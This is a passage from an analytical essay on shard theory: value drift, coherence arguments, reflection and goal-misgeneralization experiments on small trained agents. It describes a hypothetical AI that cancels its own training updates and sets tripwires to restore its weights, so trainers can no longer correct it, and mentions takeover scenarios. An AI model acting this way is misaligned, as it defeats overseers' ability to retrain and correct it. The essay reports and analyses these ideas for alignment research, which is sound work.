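### An agent that guards its own drives

Turner uses the term "value drift" for when reinforcement substantially changes the balance among the drives active in everyday situations. In 2022 he told a story, with details he said he had made up, about how an AI might learn to control this drift. Trainers first reward the AI for approaching diamonds, then give it chess games, mazes and other tasks that all end near a diamond. Besides its drive toward diamonds, the AI develops weaker drives toward power, games, human approval and reward itself.

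Eventually the AI understands its own training well enough to predict how an update will change it. If a plan would make it care less about diamonds, it predicts that the plan will lead to fewer diamonds and rejects it. But seeking power is useful in most tasks, so training keeps strengthening that drive, which might also be more active once the AI leaves training. Turner imagines that the AI could set tripwires that restore an earlier copy of its weights, limit how active each drive can become, and cancel updates it predicts will be harmful. An AI that can read and rewrite its own weights might be able to do these things, though a person can't.

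Turner's story supports the idea that drives can restrain one another, since the other drives oppose the growth of the drive toward power. But by then the drive toward diamonds already mostly controls the agent. It became dominant without suppressing the others, because every task strengthened it, while only some tasks strengthened each of the others. The toy model gives the same result when one drive keeps earning more reward than another. In the story, the smaller drives survive, and the one toward playing games still activates when a video game is nearby. Once the AI can cancel updates, though, it can also preserve the existing imbalance, and its trainers can no longer correct it.

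To protect its drives, the AI also has to know what an update will reinforce. One reader asked what an agent that likes raspberries should do if it expects a large reward for picking blueberries. The agent should avoid the blueberries if the reward would strengthen a liking for them, but pick them if avoiding them would lead training to change its drives. An agent that predicts its training wrongly could cause the drift it wanted to prevent.

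### Weak drives that agree

Control of an agent can be concentrated in one strong drive or in many weak ones that push the same way. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in response to Turner's diamond story. Pope had argued that training would produce a large collection of drives, each with a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. Wentworth replied that a mix of drives doesn't guarantee mixed behaviour, since a highly correlated group with enough of the total weight would in practice control the agent.

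Suppose 100 drives have one vote each on every plan. Thirty always vote together, and the other 70 vote independently and at random, with even odds. The 70 votes mostly cancel out, so the group of 30 gets its way more than 99.9% of the time. Even a group of 10 gets its way about 85% of the time.

Drives that grew from the same rewards are likely to be correlated. A cleaning robot might have separate drives toward full bins, bare floors and finished rounds, none of them strong, and all three would favour a plan that keeps people out of the building. Wentworth also expected proxies to fail together, because conditions that cause one to fail probably cause many to fail. Turner replied that the more interests are bargaining, the better the chance that at least one is what the designers wanted. That may be true, but the wanted drive could be present and still be outweighed every time. The objection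 is weaker if a single drive can block a plan. Wentworth allowed for that possibility but thought it required very intelligent drives, and Turner didn't expect drives to have such vetoes.

They also disagreed about how fast a small advantage grows. If trainers sometimes reward the AI for approaching a convincing fake, a drive toward things that look like diamonds fits the rewards slightly better than a drive toward real ones. Wentworth expected a drive's weight to grow exponentially with how much better it predicts reward, measured in bits. If the weight doubles with each bit, an advantage of 10 bits gives a drive 1,024 times the weight. Turner accepted that exponential growth would let a few drives, or even one, control many more situations, but he saw it as only one hypothesis and didn't think human drives work that way. Wentworth later agreed that exponential growth wasn't obvious and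 said his argument didn't depend on it. Neither offered measurements, though researchers could try to take them in a trained network.

*Value drift threat models* (2023) suggests that the influence of drives may follow a power law, with many small drives, such as an impulse to eat cake, and very few large ones, such as the impulse to avoid death. How much the largest drives dominate depends on how steep the law is. With 1,000 drives whose influence is inversely proportional to their rank, the strongest has 13% of the total and the top ten have 39%. If influence is inversely proportional to the square of the rank, the strongest alone has 61%. The essay's suggestion is based on impressions of human motives and an analogy with how power and citations are distributed among people, which isn't enough to determine how steep the law would be.

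The essay's argument about context is stronger. According to the essay, people writing moral philosophy often describe a future with no fun in it, although they care a great deal about fun, because their drive toward fun isn't very active while they write. An AI designing its successor could likewise leave out whatever it wasn't attending to at the time. Each drive is active at some point over many ordinary decisions, but most are inactive when a single decision with permanent consequences is made. One reader objected that some momentous decisions are easy, such as whether to let someone destroy the world. The essay's answer is that refusing keeps other options open, whereas a choice that fixes the future is much harder to get right.

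### Seizing control or sharing it

Chan wasn't sure that "seize" was the right word. If shard theory is correct, he expected an agent's drives to become more agentic on average as the agent grew more coherent, but he didn't know whether this would look like some drives taking control from others or like drives merging and reconciling. A drive that reconciles with the others still has some weight in the agent's plan, while one that they crowd out has none in the situations they control.

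*Broad Picture of Human Values* argues that people have a planner whose goal is to satisfy all of their drives, weighted by strength. Its evidence is that people sometimes change their habits quickly after hearing an argument. Someone who discovers utilitarianism, for example, may stop giving to a local charity, even though a newly formed utilitarian drive should be far too weak to override a habit from childhood. The planner might be separate from the drives, or it might be a coalition of the more advanced ones. A deep trauma or love for a child can still override it.

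Such a planner would protect the weaker drives from complete neglect, but it would have wide discretion. It could treat a fear of spiders as a genuine dislike to respect or as an unwanted reflex to remove. The essay accepts that a planner might destroy some drives for the good of the rest, and that a bad argument could persuade it to do so. The drives it planned to remove could bid against the plan, but only if they were active and responded to the planner's predictions.

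If a planner or a planning drive does take over, shard theory may only describe agents before that point. One participant in the online discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* had objected to the theory that a more agentic shard would eventually take control, then found that Chan listed this as one of the theory's theses. They asked whether the theory was meant to cover only an intermediate stage. Another participant thought it described current language models fairly well, but called it a better theory of animals than of adult humans. They thought a more intelligent and reflective system would by default become a maximizer or come to pursue reward.

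A commenter on Chan's summary had already argued against treating the planner as a replacement for the shards. The commenter wrote that shards carry out each step when an agent plans, evaluates and acts, so a more coherent agent would still consist of shards. This is a reasonable point about the agent's makeup, but it doesn't settle how the agent behaves. A planner built entirely from context-activated parts could still pursue one goal everywhere if the parts serving that goal were active in every situation it met.

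## Whether reflection would merge the drives into one goal

A planning drive can gain control by keeping the agent out of situations that strengthen competing drives. Drives might also merge into one goal without any of them losing. An agent that can predict its own behaviour may find that its drives keep undoing each other's work and revise them until they stop. This self-examination and revision is called reflection. The main reason to expect reflection to produce a single goal is the coherence argument, which starts from what an agent loses by changing its mind.

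### Paying to change one's mind

Suppose the cleaning robot can book one job for tomorrow, either clearing rubbish or helping the staff, and each change to the booking uses 1 unit of battery charge. It has booked clearing rubbish, but on its evening round it passes some staff, which activates its drive to comply, so it changes the booking to helping. In the next empty corridor only the drive to collect rubbish is active, so it changes the booking back. After ten changes it has the booking it started with and 10 units less charge. Philosophers call this a money pump, because someone who took a fee for each change could keep collecting it.

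Switching isn't always a waste, since a robot that pays to swap its brush for a mop whenever it moves from carpet to tiles gets some use out of each tool. Switching the bookings is a pure loss because the robot gains nothing from holding either one before tomorrow comes. Drives that depend on context therefore cause this problem only when they push toward incompatible results in the same future. A reflex doesn't respond to tomorrow's booking, so the money pump becomes a bigger threat as drives come to involve planning.

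Planning also gives the agent a reason to stop changing the booking. If the robot predicts all ten changes, and both jobs need charge, almost any settlement is better for both drives than continuing to switch. The robot could toss a coin and stick to the result, which would give each drive an even chance and save the 10 units of charge. Or it could rank the two jobs permanently, which would settle later evenings too. A robot that doesn't look ahead has no reason to stop, because the active drive gets the booking it favours at each step. Only its trainers could then remove the habit, by rewarding robots that waste less charge.

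Many AI safety researchers generalized from cases like this one. They argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would avoid all such losses, and that to do so it would have to act as if it maximized expected utility. An expected utility maximizer gives every outcome a number and picks the option whose outcomes have the highest probability-weighted average. If they are right, an agent with many drives will turn into a maximizer as it becomes more capable.

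### What the theorems prove

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, reviewed the theorems that researchers had cited for this conclusion and reports in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them states it. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, proves that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. It does not cover losses or exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem does concern policies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent can rank all its options. There are also money-pump arguments for each of the four conditions, but Thornley points out that these depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

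For an agent with several drives, the important condition is completeness, which requires that the agent either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference between two pots of ten dollars, where adding a dollar to one pot would make the person prefer it. The robot could have a preferential gap between an hour of clearing rubbish and an hour of helping staff, since it might still prefer neither if there were slightly more rubbish to clear.

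An agent with a preferential gap can end up worse off. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. But the owner's preferences don't require the second swap, and Thornley suggests preventing it with a rule never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. If the robot followed this rule, it could spend 1 unit of charge to change from rubbish to helping, but it wouldn't spend another to change back. That would leave it with the original booking and 2 units less charge, which is worse for both drives than never having changed. The robot would lose at most 1 unit and never have to decide which job is better.

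Thornley shows that, given some assumptions, an agent can follow the rule without acting against its preferences. Its strict preferences must be transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C). It must also know which trades are coming and be able to reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. This takes a lot of foresight, but no more than the robot would need to foresee the money pump. The rule must also be active in every situation, which is a harder requirement for an agent made of shards. In the empty corridor, the drive to collect rubbish still favours paying to change back, and only the rule opposes it. So something in the agent must work across contexts, although it needn't be a goal.

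### A committee and its contracts

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) had described another agent that resists money pumps without having a single ranking. In its example, the agent is a committee of two that chooses pizza toppings and changes its order only if both members agree. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it already has. Nobody can charge it for a series of trades that ends where it began, because one member would veto the first trade.

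Wentworth argued that a committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles, provided the number of options is finite. Some preferences need more members than others, and two are enough for the pizza example. He also gave the real example of financial markets. Traders accept only deals that don't leave them worse off, so a market is hard to exploit. But what the market as a whole holds at given prices depends on which traders grew rich earlier, so no single utility function describes it.

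If both of the robot's drives could veto every booking, it would keep its first booking and lose no charge. But unlike a committee member, who is present at every vote, the drive to collect rubbish can't veto anything while it's inactive. The robot would therefore change its booking near the staff, change it back in the corridor, and lose the same 10 units as before. So a committee is a good model of several planning drives, but a poor model of the simpler shards that Turner and Pope described.

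Wentworth later decided that even a committee of planners wouldn't last. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published a version of one of their conversations as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, convinced him that members who can sign contracts will come to act as a single maximizer. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), with themselves as the committee. They score three of the toppings like this:

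| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. But when they have mushroom, Wentworth vetoes trading it for anchovy, and when they have anchovy, Lorell vetoes trading it for pepperoni. They could do better by giving up these two vetoes, so that they sometimes trade mushroom for anchovy and sometimes trade anchovy for pepperoni.

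Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that on 30 evenings they have mushroom and are offered only a swap to anchovy, and on 90 evenings they have anchovy and are offered only a swap to pepperoni. If both simply give up their vetoes, Lorell loses anchovy too often and ends up worse off. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize. When they sign the contract, Wentworth gives up his veto for certain, and a random draw gives Lorell a one in three chance of giving up his. On average they then have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom.

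| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Wentworth's total | Lorell's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 30 | 90 | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 30 | 90 | 300 | 270 |
| Randomized contract (average) | 0 | 90 | 30 | 180 | 330 |

Wentworth and Lorell claim that members can always find such a contract when one option is better than another for everyone and a third option isn't comparable with either. Once no such cases remain, a utility function describes the committee's choices. They conclude that a committee free to make contracts will keep signing them until it becomes a single maximizer.

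They acknowledge two weak points. The members have to agree about which offers are likely, and they have to think ahead when they sign the contract, even though they ignore the future when they vote on each pizza. One reader added that contracts can be expensive, and that even rational negotiators sometimes miss a deal that would benefit both, because each has private information about its value. Information might be harder to hide between drives that share one world model, although Turner's story of the atheist who converts for her partner depends on some drives hiding information from others.

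The contract is even harder for drives to make and keep than for people. A drive has to represent a trade that will benefit it in situations where it's inactive, and something has to make it keep the contract when it's active and would do better by breaking it. Reflexes can't meet either requirement. But Wentworth and Lorell note that the members needn't write the contract themselves, since a designer or a training process could choose the committee's preferences in advance. Merging would then require only training that penalizes the losses, not reflection by the agent.

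### Looking ahead instead of merging

Thornley replied that the pizza committee needs a contract only because its members vote without looking ahead. He proposed a broader rule, the Caprice Rule. Under it, the agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, then chooses freely among the rest. A committee that knows it can swap anchovy for pepperoni later will accept the anchovy now. It gets the same benefit as from the contract, without ever having to rank anchovy against the other two.

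Wentworth objected that an agent can think about the future and still not know which offers it will get. Thornley replied that the agent can treat the uncertain future as a gamble. If it has a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni later, accepting anchovy is a gamble between anchovy and pepperoni, and the committee can compare that gamble with keeping the mushroom. If the committee has no preference either way, neither choice is a mistake.

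He then posed a dilemma for the coherence argument. An agent that looks ahead can avoid the losses without completing its preferences, and an agent that doesn't look ahead never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. This seems right for pressure from the agent's own reasoning, but it doesn't rule out pressure from a designer or from training.

Even that pressure depends on the environment. Imagine a short-sighted agent that has to choose between A and B and has no preference. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an improved version of A, and half the time, choosing A would have led to an improved version of B. If it chooses A with probability $p$, it misses an improvement with probability

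$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$$

so giving it a firm preference doesn't help. If the first case comes up 60% of the time, always choosing B reduces the misses to 40%, but to get lower than that the designer has to make the agent look ahead. So training that rewards fewer losses might produce foresight and not a single ranking.

Thornley acknowledged a weakness in his position. A reader pointed out that under his rule each past choice restricts later ones, so the agent gradually fills in its ranking. Thornley agreed, but said this might take a very long time or never finish, depending on which options come up. He also conceded that an agent has no obvious reason to protect a preferential gap. If it somehow came to prefer the album to the egg, it would choose the album, and that choice is acceptable under its present preferences. This matters to him because he hopes to use such gaps to build AIs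 that don't resist being shut down.

Together these arguments show that avoiding waste neither forces an agent to merge its drives nor gives it a reason to keep them separate. So whether it merges them, and into what, depends on what the drives favour when the agent reflects.

### Which drives survive reflection

In Turner's story about an AI trained to approach diamonds, the drives merge. By the time the AI can protect itself from unwanted updates, it has separate drives toward acquiring diamonds, making them and looking at them, along with weaker drives toward other things. These drives sometimes conflict. For example, the AI might go to look at nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. It would satisfy both drives better if it acquired the distant diamonds first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. So the AI rewrites itself to remove such conflicts,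 in what Turner calls a "values handshake", and ends up with one stable utility function that is active in every context.

The drive to acquire diamonds influences that function most, partly because of the training Turner imagines. The trainers let the AI choose between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and rewarded it for taking the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. This strengthened a drive that behaves much like a maximizer.

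Turner had argued that trained agents don't start out with a single objective, but he accepted that they might acquire one. He said elsewhere that many kinds of shard-based minds would settle into maximizing expected utility, though he considered this a fairly mild claim. In his view, an agent's existing drives determine which utility function it adopts, so it would reject any function whose predictable results those drives disfavour. An agent that cares about dogs and diamonds wouldn't adopt a function that led it to fill the universe with things that barely resemble either. A reader replied that the AI might predict the results badly, or that competition with other AIs might force it to merge its drives before it was ready. The reader also asked why a function that suited the AI's drives would be safe for people. That last question is the hardest for Turner's view because it applies even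 if the AI makes no mistakes.

Soares doubted that the diamonds would survive the process. He argued that the result of reflection depends heavily on how an agent resolves its internal conflicts. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could decide to care about people who are far away, or could conclude that the reluctance to kill at close range was only squeamishness. Either decision would resolve the conflict, but the two would leave that person with very different values.

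He also warned against assuming that the strongest drive wins. His example is someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The unease might still be what remains after reflection, because the outcome can depend on how reflection works. Suppose the enjoyment has a strength of 8 and the unease a strength of 2. If reflection adds up the strengths, the enjoyment wins. If it instead removes any drive that another drive is directed against, the enjoyment goes and the unease stays, because the unease is directed against the enjoyment and no drive is directed against the unease.

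Turner agreed that reflection could be sensitive in some ways, but he thought Soares had overlooked a simple argument. If the drive toward diamonds mostly controls the AI while it chooses a utility function, the AI will predict that some functions lead to fewer diamonds and reject them. He also thought the mockery example was a special case, because enjoyment of mockery is vulnerable to reflection only through its direct conflict with other strong drives, such as kindness. Drives to make diamonds and staples compete only for materials and energy, which can be divided between them. For example, one kind of comet might be better for staples and another for diamonds.

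Turner's argument is sound if its condition holds, but Soares disputed the condition. Training an AI to think well also strengthens drives toward understanding the world and using its memory efficiently, and Soares saw no reason why the drive toward diamonds should prevail over those. Turner's account of the handshake makes this worry more serious, because it involves only the drives that are active at the time. Looking at a diamond activates the AI's drive toward diamonds, but working out how to revise its own drives might mostly activate those related to planning and self-control.

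One reader of the exchange predicted that this would decide the outcome. The reader feels an urge to eat ice cream when they see it, but doesn't think eating it is a fundamental moral good and wouldn't expect the urge to survive reflection as a value. In an AI, the drives that survive might be those most closely tied to the planner, such as doing science or seeking power. Many drives designers want for safety could be more like the urge for ice cream. If so, reflection would favour the same planning drives that can already crowd out simpler ones.

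Another reader suggested treating reflection as a context like any other. Trainers could put the AI in situations where it examines its own drives, and reward it for concluding that it wants diamonds. This follows from the update rule, but the AI's stated conclusion is only a proxy for its drives. The reward would strengthen whatever produced the conclusion, which might be a drive toward diamonds or just a habit of claiming to have one.

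### From a reflex to a value

Reflection also has to turn drives that apply in a few situations into values that apply in all of them. In *Broad Picture of Human Values*, Thane Ruthenis describes this problem for a planner that tries to satisfy the weighted sum of all a person's drives. Computing this sum requires knowing what would satisfy each drive in every situation, but many drives are only reactions and don't contain that information. Ruthenis compares the planner's job to compiling a program with type errors.

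Reflection sometimes has one clear answer, as when a person who likes winning sits down to play chess and can work out that winning means checkmate. Other cases have several reasonable answers. Someone raised to consider certain acts wrong might treat those habits as values and follow them as strict rules. Or they might decide that the habits were useful means of making people happy, and become a utilitarian who breaks the rules when that makes people happier. The planner could give every drive its correct weight and still reach either result, so knowing the weights isn't enough to predict the merged goal.

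Ruthenis went further in a debate with a critic of the essay. He said shard theory describes the stage between a collection of simple reactions and a mind that pursues one goal everywhere, and he expected that mind to emerge eventually. To show how a planner might get there, he imagined accepting a bet to sleep in a haunted house. His fear of spiders doesn't stop him, because he never pictures the night in enough detail to think of spiders. If he had already noticed that he dislikes them, he could check every plan for spiders, including plans unlike any that had frightened him before. In this way the planner takes over from the drive and applies the drive's goal more widely.

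The critic replied that checking for spiders accomplishes nothing unless something in the person still objects to finding one, and that this something is the original drive. The critic also doubted that people often give up their early values for a philosophy, and argued that most children who start out wanting not to kill, to cheer people up and to be good friends still want these things as reflective adults, even if some of them call themselves utilitarians. Ruthenis answered that most people don't take their ideologies seriously, but that he expected a superintelligence to do so.

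The critic has better evidence about people, because Ruthenis had to rely on a small minority who try hard to live by abstract conclusions. But people can't rewrite their own brains and have limited time for philosophy, so their stability is weak evidence about an agent without those limits.

Richard Ngo described another way for drives to become one goal in his essay *Value systematization* (2023). He defined value systematization as a process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Utilitarianism is the standard human example, because it reduces many separate moral rules to one principle about welfare. Ngo considered value systematization the most plausible way for advanced AIs to develop broad, misaligned goals that would give them a reason to take over.

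If a cleaning robot's drives toward full bins, bare floors and finished rounds strike a bargain, each remains as a term in the merged goal, and the robot gives up some of one only in exchange for more of another. If the robot systematizes the drives instead, it might conclude that all three were about order. A bare floor would then matter only as an instance of order, and the robot would mess up the floor if that made the rest of the building more orderly. The robot can systematize its drives even if it has lost nothing through conflict between them, as long as it can form the broader concept and something in it favours simplicity. The old drives could still oppose the change, but only if they respond to predictions that the new value will sometimes override them.

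Bargaining doesn't remove the need for a broader rule. Udell's *Shard Theory* compares drives that negotiate a common policy to a philosopher looking for a moral theory that fits all their intuitions. The bargain doesn't settle what the policy should be outside the drives' own contexts, so very different rules can satisfy all of the drives. For example, "keep rubbish out of rooms that people use" and "keep the total amount of rubbish as low as possible" might require the same actions in every office the robot has cleaned. At a landfill, the first rule requires nothing and the second requires an enormous amount of work. None of the robot's drives was ever active at a landfill, so none conflicts with either rule there.

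Before the bargain, the robot might have done nothing in particular at the landfill. Afterwards, it has a rule that may apply there. Which rule it has may depend on something as incidental as which one it thought of first, and the robot would behave the same under either rule in any test conducted only in offices. Reflection can therefore extend an agent's goals into new situations even when every drive gets what it bargained for.

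### How much reflection is worth

Checking drives for conflicts pair by pair takes time. An agent with 20 drives has 190 pairs that might conflict, and one with 1,000 drives has 499,500. At one minute per pair, the first agent would finish in a little over three hours and the second in about 347 days. A general principle could settle many pairs at once, so systematizing is attractive to an agent in a hurry, but it also makes the agent more likely to lose something it cared about.

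In Turner's story, the AI merges its drives only after it has killed everyone and removed any competitors, so it has as much time as it likes to test each change on copies of itself and undo the ones that go wrong. This makes his prediction of a careful merger more plausible, but less applicable to an AI that is still working among people and other AIs. If such an AI's weights are fixed, it can't rewrite its drives at all. It could write down a rule to consult later, but a drive active at that point might still override the rule.

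An agent also has little reason to resolve conflicts it doesn't expect to have. Turner made this point about the agent that cares about dogs and diamonds, which wouldn't spend much computation on a policy for strange situations. In the booking example, if working out a ranking uses 15 units of charge, it saves charge overall only if the robot expects that it would otherwise change its booking more than 15 times. An agent that reasons this way would merge the drives that conflict every day and leave the others alone. Its choices could then look highly consistent when researchers tested it on familiar questions, but a rare situation could still activate a drive it had never reconciled with the rest.

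## What experiments on small trained agents found

Only a new situation shows which proxy an agent has learned, as with the cleaning robot that had only seen green bins. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues created such situations by moving the object that gave reward. They were looking for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what earned reward.

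### Moving the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

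Success rates can hide this failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path anyway. In a repeat of the experiment for *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and went right past it.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level went after coins anywhere. Location had a more persistent influence in a maze game where the agent looks for cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner kept going there, and location still influenced agents unless they were trained with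 the cheese spread over quite a large region. This fits Udell's expectation that a proxy keeps some influence if it even slightly increases reward, although in CoinRun most of that influence disappeared quickly.

The experiment most relevant to boundedness involved keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Training had never given the agent a reason to stop collecting keys, and it didn't stop when it had enough. But each maze held only a few keys, so we can't tell whether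 the agent would go to extreme lengths to get more.

Langosco and colleagues also found that one training run can produce different proxies in different parts of a system. Their method trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which guides the actor's updates by estimating how much reward will follow. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest ratings when the agent was touching the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, leaving the position its critic rated highest. This supports Turner's point that an agent can learn from a grader without making high grades its goal. The test is weak, though, because the critic doesn't affect the agent's moves once training ends.

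### Cheese or corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, studied the internals of one of the maze networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. It has 3.5 million weights, takes a picture of the whole maze as input and outputs a probability for each of five actions.

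Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside that region and the agent had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. They call the place where the paths split the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, making about 38% fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close to the top-right corner. It was also more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the decision square, whether measured in steps or in a straight line.

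Turner had used shard theory to predict the effect of straight-line distance. Training discounts reward that comes later, so only the number of steps to the cheese would matter to an agent that maximized reward. A drive activated by the sight of nearby cheese could also respond to cheese just behind a wall, even if the path to it was long.

The evidence for this effect is thin. Removing the straight-line distance to the cheese lowers the model's accuracy by only 0.7 points, to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues also fitted the model to 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes. This distance had the expected effect in nine of them, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The distance from the cheese to the corner is a much more reliable predictor. A greater distance made cheese-seeking less likely in all 13 networks, and removing this variable lowers the accuracy for the main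 network to 75.9%. The best-supported finding is therefore that cheese has the most influence near where it was placed in training, which shard theory also predicts.

"Cheese" and "corner" only roughly describe what the network pursues. In some mazes, the agent went to neither and settled somewhere along the right-hand side.

### Editing the network

Halfway through the network, its response to a maze is 32,768 numbers, called activations, arranged in 128 grids called channels. Each position in a grid corresponds to a part of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 with high activations wherever the cheese was.

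They tested whether the network uses these channels to locate the cheese by copying the channels' activations from one maze into a run on another. The swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The contrast was smaller when they averaged the change in action probabilities over all the squares in 30 mazes, which was 1.26% when the cheese locations were unrelated and 0.88% when they matched. Much of this change therefore came from something other than the location of the cheese.

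The researchers then set a single activation to a high value, as if there were cheese at the corresponding point, and the agent often went there. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route, which puts long and short routes on the same scale. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the real cheese removed, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a probability of 0.647 at each step, the agent would follow a ten-step route without a wrong move about 1.3% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. Targets far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other, undiscovered cheese-seeking circuits.

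Mini and colleagues also edited all the channels at once. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without its cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector at every step made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

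Since the two edits work independently, the network probably handles cheese and corner with partly separate circuits, as shard theory would suggest. It is less clear that the circuits make competing bids. If the cheese vector represented the strength of a bid, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more, but it did not. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Subtracting the vector may therefore remove the information that there is cheese at a particular spot without weakening the drive toward cheese.

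Mini and colleagues didn't identify a planner that could receive bids, and a network that turns each picture directly into move probabilities may not need one. The mazes also couldn't show whether the drive toward cheese is bounded, because the episode ends when the agent reaches the cheese.

In the exchange with Ngo, Turner later explained why he had stopped writing about the theory. He had burned out, he felt that he wasn't getting his intuitions across, and further theory seemed less important while he hadn't confirmed by experiment some of his basic suspicions, such as that real-world systems develop several shards, each active in its own situations. He added that he had since found such evidence in the maze study.

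That is a fair description of what the study supports, but the evidence comes from one small network. The researchers chose that network because they knew its goals had misgeneralized, so the study doesn't show how common such networks are. The suspicion Turner mentioned is also only the first part of shard theory. The dispute over whether one drive takes control depends more on what happens when a network can plan.

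### Networks that learn to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by model-free training, without a built-in planner.

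The researchers first trained probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. The probes looked for concepts that a plan would need, such as the direction a box will later move. They then examined how the network built plans from these concepts. Finally, they altered the plans inside the network and confirmed that this changed the agent's behaviour. The last step matters because a probe may find information that the network never uses.

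The network's method strongly resembled a bidirectional search, which works forward from the present position and backward from the goal until the two meet. The plans emerged together with the ability to benefit from extra computing time. Taufeeque and colleagues also analysed a model-free agent of this kind in work from 2024 and 2025. The 2025 post *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes both groups as finding long-range planning by bidirectional search.

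These findings support Gwern's argument that model-free training can produce a network that plans. They also make it more plausible that reward could teach planning, as in Turner and Pope's story about the baby. But they don't show how a learned planner would treat several drives, because Sokoban has only one objective. Two boxes may get in each other's way, but a solution has to place both. According to the same post, researchers also have no feasible way to redirect the agent toward another goal in Sokoban.

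Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, has more goals. It rewards the player for many achievements, some of which have prerequisites. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. For the 2025 post, the researcher trained a network with about 5 million weights on a billion steps of the game, then looked for goals inside the network.

The first attempt used probes on the agent's activations to predict what it would achieve, gather, craft or interact with next. These probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's observations. The player's surroundings and inventory often make the next move obvious, so the two kinds of probe could easily perform alike even if the network represented a goal. However, editing the activations along the directions the probes had found also failed to make the agent pursue other goals.

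The second attempt had more success. The researcher trained copies of the agent further, each on a single reward, such as one for killing cows or making torches, and penalized large changes to the weights. When the researcher copied only the most-changed weights (between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million) back into the original agent, it did as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. Most pairs of these changes could be combined to produce an agent that pursued both goals. The changes for hunting zombies and for hunting skeletons overlapped heavily, as one would expect if both use the same fighting skills.

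According to the post, the result probably shows immediate associations, "like a shard activating when certain conditions apply", rather than long-range planning that researchers could redirect. This is some evidence that drives can coexist in separate parts of a network. However, the extra training may have created or greatly strengthened those drives, so the result doesn't show how the original agent balanced its own. The Sokoban agent plans but has only one objective, while the Craftax agent has many goals but shows no sign of a planner that chooses among them. Neither experiment tests whether a drive that involves planning would crowd out one that doesn't.

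### Training on one goal after another

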